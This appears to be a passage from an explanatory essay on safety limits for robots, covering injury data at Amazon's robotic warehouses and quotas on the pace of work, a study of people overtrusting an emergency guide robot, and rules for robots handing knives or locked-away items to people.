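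Limits on the robots' force or on how close they could come to people would not have protected her back. A lower speed limit might not have helped either, because her pace came from the quota and the managers who enforced it. If each robot had taken twice as long to arrive, Amazon could have used more of them and kept a queue of racks waiting at her station.

### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

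Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied injury records from 2016 to 2020 at 141 Amazon fulfilment centres, the warehouses where workers store goods and pack orders. The centres with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries (those that make someone miss work) and 77% more non-severe ones than the centres without robots.

Whether robots are associated with more injuries in total depends on the ratio of severe injuries to others. The two percentages cancel out if severe injuries are about 1.9 times as common as the others at a centre without robots. Across all of Amazon's warehouses, the ratio was about 2.3 in 2018 and 1.3 in 2019, according to figures in *Primed for Pain* (2021), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American labour unions. Those ratios fall on either side of 1.9, so the total could have been higher or lower with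 robots.

The researchers attribute this to robots taking over the heavy lifting and long walks, which cause many of the worst accidents, and leaving people with a narrower, faster job. In warehouses without robots, workers often walk 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) a day on concrete, Anway writes. Carrier Management (2020), citing an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, reported that workers there had to scan about 100 items an hour, compared with as many as 400 in robotic centres.

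Burtch and colleagues also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, people who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting" but described much higher targets and a routine so repetitive that some "zone out".

The best evidence for the explanation comes from busy periods such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale. The researchers compared how much injuries rose at these times in robotic centres and in the others, looking separately at sprains and strains and at other injuries, such as cuts, fractures and bruises. In the robotic centres, sprains and strains rose more than the other injuries, as one would expect if the cause was people repeating the same movements faster. If busy periods were dangerous only because the buildings were crowded with new staff, all of these injuries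 should have risen together.

Amazon decided which centres got robots, so the study, like any comparison of this kind, cannot fully rule out that those centres differed from the rest in other ways that affect injuries.

### Why other counts disagree

Reveal analysed internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was 50% higher in those with robots, according to Engadget. The Strategic Organizing Center found a similar gap in 2019, with 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic centres and 5.1 at comparable centres without robots. However, Amazon says that its robotics sites had lower injury rates than its other sites in 2022, both for all recorded injuries and for those that caused someone to miss at least a day of work.

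Part of the disagreement is about words. Employers in the United States must record any work injury that needs more than first aid, and the analyses divide these injuries differently:

| What happens to the worker | Burtch and colleagues | Reveal and the Strategic Organizing Center |
|---|---|---|
| Misses work | Severe | Serious |
| Moves to lighter duties | Non-severe | Serious |
| Gets treatment and keeps the same job | Non-severe | Not serious |

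A strained back that puts someone on light duty is therefore non-severe in one analysis and serious in the other. The union coalition's label, "serious," seems closer to how such an injury feels. The Strategic Organizing Center's *The Injury Machine* reports that serious injuries at Amazon warehouses in 2021 led to an average of 62 days of missed work or light duty.

The definitions do not explain the whole gap, however. About two-thirds of Amazon's serious injuries in 2019 involved missed work. If the same was true of the centres without robots, their 5.1 serious injuries consisted of about 3.3 with missed work and 1.8 with light duty. Applying Burtch and colleagues' percentages, a 40% reduction in the first number and a 77% increase in the second, gives 2.0 and 3.1, which again add up to 5.1. Robotic centres would then have roughly the same rate of serious injury as the others, but their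 actual rate was 7.9.

The rest of the gap probably comes from what each side compared. The union coalition totalled the injuries and working hours in each group of centres for one year, and included only centres that handle small and medium-sized items. Burtch and colleagues estimated an association over five years in a different set of buildings.

The 40% figure is also harder to interpret because Amazon began creating temporary light jobs for injured workers in 2018. The share of serious injuries that led to missed work fell from 78% in 2017 to 44% in 2020, according to *The Injury Machine*. If robotic centres moved injured people into light jobs sooner or more often than other centres did, some of the apparent fall in severe injuries was only a change in how injuries were classified. By 2021, both kinds of centre had almost the same rate of injuries with missed work, about 1.5 per 100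 workers, but the rate of light-duty injuries was 4.9 per 100 at robotic centres and 3.5 at the others.

Amazon's claim about 2022 is hard to assess because the company gave no figures and did not say which buildings it compared. If the sites without robots included delivery stations, where packages go just before the final drive to the customer, the sites with robots would look safer by comparison. The Strategic Organizing Center found higher injury rates at delivery stations than at fulfilment centres.

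Amazon and the unions each have an interest in the answer. But the union coalition's 2021 figures and the academic study both show that robotic centres had more injuries that left people working in pain. Amazon's published figures do not list these injuries separately.

### A limit on the pace of work

The pandemic provided a rough test of whether the robots or the pace of work caused injuries. In March 2020, Amazon stopped disciplining warehouse workers for being slow. Its injury rates fell by 40% from 2019 levels, according to *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's Democratic-led majority staff. The gap in injury rates between robotic and other centres also narrowed, from 54% in 2019 to 14% in 2020, then widened to 28% in 2021 after Amazon resumed the discipline. The 2020 and 2021 gaps appear to cover all recorded injuries instead of only serious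 ones, so they are not strictly comparable with the 2019 gap.

The robots were there throughout, which suggests that much of the extra harm came from the pressure to keep up with them. But Amazon also made other changes in 2020, such as letting workers take unlimited unpaid time off for two months.

An internal Amazon team, Project Soteria, tried to separate these causes using data on about 423,000 employees. It concluded that pausing the discipline had helped reduce injuries and recommended keeping the pause, but Amazon's leaders rejected the recommendation. A second internal team later disputed part of Soteria's work. It found that people who handled 250 items an hour had almost half the injury rate of people who handled 100. The second team acknowledged that people who are already hurt slow down, so this difference does not show that working fast is safe.

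Amazon calls Soteria's analysis flawed. It also points out that a judge in Washington state, after six weeks of testimony, ruled that regulators had not shown that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous. That ruling is a serious point in Amazon's favour, although it doesn't establish that the pace was safe.

Another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated that workers who pick items from racks that robots bring should make no more than 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to avoid excessive strain on the lower back. The workers averaged 2,398. With an hour of breaks, that is one pick every 13.5 seconds, compared with one every 16.7 seconds at the limit.

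The Senate report says that the limit would have cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. This figure looks doubtful because the number of picks would have fallen by exactly the same percentage. Elderwand may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. It also estimated that every 100 extra picks raise the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies that the limit would have reduced injuries by only 3% or 4%.

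Under the proposal, the software at each station would have stopped assigning items to anyone who worked too fast and told them to take a break. Amazon says a pilot showed that this was ineffective. But one of its own witnesses testified that the software could not enforce the limit because of the way it sampled people's work. So the pilot is evidence against the software, but it did not settle whether picking fewer items would have reduced injuries.

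A limit on picks is as easy to check as a limit on force, because the station already counts every scan. Choosing the number is harder, since it depends on how much work a human back can sustain and how people behave under the limit. Some workers told the Senate committee that Amazon expected 350 picks an hour. At that rate they would reach a daily cap of 1,940 after about five and a half hours, so the cap would still allow a punishing pace for half the shift. A cap of 36 picks in any ten minutes would prevent that pace.

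Amazon would also have to lower its targets to match, or workers would get warnings for obeying the software. California passed a law regulating warehouse quotas in 2021, so lawmakers can also impose this kind of limit.

### Following a robot through smoke

A robot that gives directions can lead people into danger even if it stands still and only points. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li et al., 2016) tested whether people would follow such a robot after watching it make mistakes.

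The researchers, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had a robot guide 26 volunteers one at a time to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in circles before reaching the right one. A hidden researcher was steering it and made these mistakes deliberately. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor outside and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, although they could have left the way they had come in.

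All 26 followed the robot. The 13 who had just seen it get lost did the same as everyone else.

The exit the robot pointed to was real, so following it was not necessarily foolish. The researchers therefore tested a few more people with robots that performed worse. An experimenter told some volunteers that the robot had broken down, while others saw it point to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Most of those directed to the dark room still did not leave the way they had come in.

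The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' doubts about these results. The volunteers may have guessed they were in no real danger, or followed the robot to be polite or to complete the experiment. Many were young university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. There was also smoke in the corridor they had come through, which could have made the familiar exit look like the worse choice.

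The sample was also small. If one person in five would ignore a robot that had just got lost, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about 5% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that many people will follow such a robot, but not that nearly everyone will.

Later support comes mostly from the same researchers. In the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024), a co-author of the paper, reported that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. The evidence would be more convincing if an independent group ran the experiment with older people in a building they knew well.

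The emergency seems to have mattered. In other experiments without one, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to Computerworld (2016). A company that tested its guide robot only in calm conditions might wrongly expect people in a fire to stop following the robot after it made a mistake.

### What a robot may tell people to do

Limits on force and speed have no effect on a pointing arm, but a designer could limit which directions the robot gives, for instance by having it point only to exits on the building's approved fire plan. This would have ruled out the dark room. It would not help if the fire was in front of an approved exit, unless the robot also received data from smoke detectors.

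A second rule could turn off the robot's signals after any navigation error until somebody had checked the robot. The robot can apply this rule without predicting anything, as long as it detects the error. In the Georgia Tech experiment, the rule would have turned off the signals for 13 of the 26 people.

If a robot stays silent when its directions would have been right, people lose useful guidance. Suppose 80% of people find a safe exit on their own and the robot points to one 95% of the time. More people will then get out safely if they follow it. If its accuracy drops to 70% after an error, people are better off without it. To decide when the robot should stay silent, the designer needs to know how often people find a safe exit alone, as well as how often the robot points to one.

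A spoken warning such as "I may be wrong" would be easier to implement than either rule, but it probably would not do much because the volunteers had already seen that the robot could be wrong. Only a mistake during the emergency reliably deterred some people from following the robot, and that is too late to be a safeguard.

The way a robot presents itself may matter more than its disclaimers. The Georgia Tech robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. In the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), Robinette wonders whether people would leave their babies with a robot with a "child-care robot" sign. A manufacturer could refuse to put such a label on a robot, or to let the robot describe itself that way, until tests showed that it could do the job. This rule would limit what people are led to believe about the robot without restricting its movements.

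### Handing over a knife

When a robot hands someone a dangerous object, the person who takes it decides what happens next. Research on handovers has mostly dealt with the moment the object changes hands. *Object Handovers*, a 2020 review of the field, calls safety one of the biggest challenges when a person gives something to a robot, because the robot has to avoid touching the giver's hand.

Other researchers study how to pass an object well. *A Study of Human-Robot Handover through Human-Human Object Transfer* (2023) used a touch sensor to examine how people change their movements when the object could hurt someone, so that robots could learn to do the same. *Intent-Handover* (2025) tested a robot that grips an object to suit what the person will do with it. People rated this robot's safety 6.1 on average, compared with 3.9 for a version that chose its grip based only on whether it could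 hold the object.

These methods make a handover safer for someone who uses the knife properly, but they don't keep the knife from the wrong person. Offering the handle first protects the receiver's fingers, but it also gives a toddler, or an adult who means to stab somebody, a knife that is ready to use. The robot's grip, speed and release can be the same whether it hands the knife to a cook or a child.

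The limit therefore has to cover which objects the robot hands to whom. A robot could refuse to give sharp objects to anyone it has not recognised as an adult. If it mistook an adult for a child once in 100 handovers, a household that asked for a knife three times a day would be wrongly refused about once a month. The robot could make these refusals less inconvenient by putting the knife on a high counter, within an adult's reach but out of a toddler's.

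A robot can judge a person's age at least partly by sight, but it usually can't see what an adult intends. If it hears a threat or sees a fight, it should not hand over the knife, but it usually has no such evidence. Refusing every adult would prevent few stabbings, because most adults can get a knife from the kitchen drawer themselves.

The robot makes more difference when it can reach something the person cannot. If a visitor asks it for pills from a locked cabinet, the robot may be the visitor's only way to get them. The visitor's misuse would not automatically excuse the robot's maker in court, as with the detonators that boys stole from the New Zealand quarry. A simple rule would be that the robot never gives people anything they could not have fetched themselves.

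Applied strictly, though, that rule would stop the robot from fetching a glass of water for someone who cannot get out of bed. The robot would have to distinguish things that are merely out of reach from things that somebody has locked away. A family could mark the locked cabinet and list who may have what is inside.
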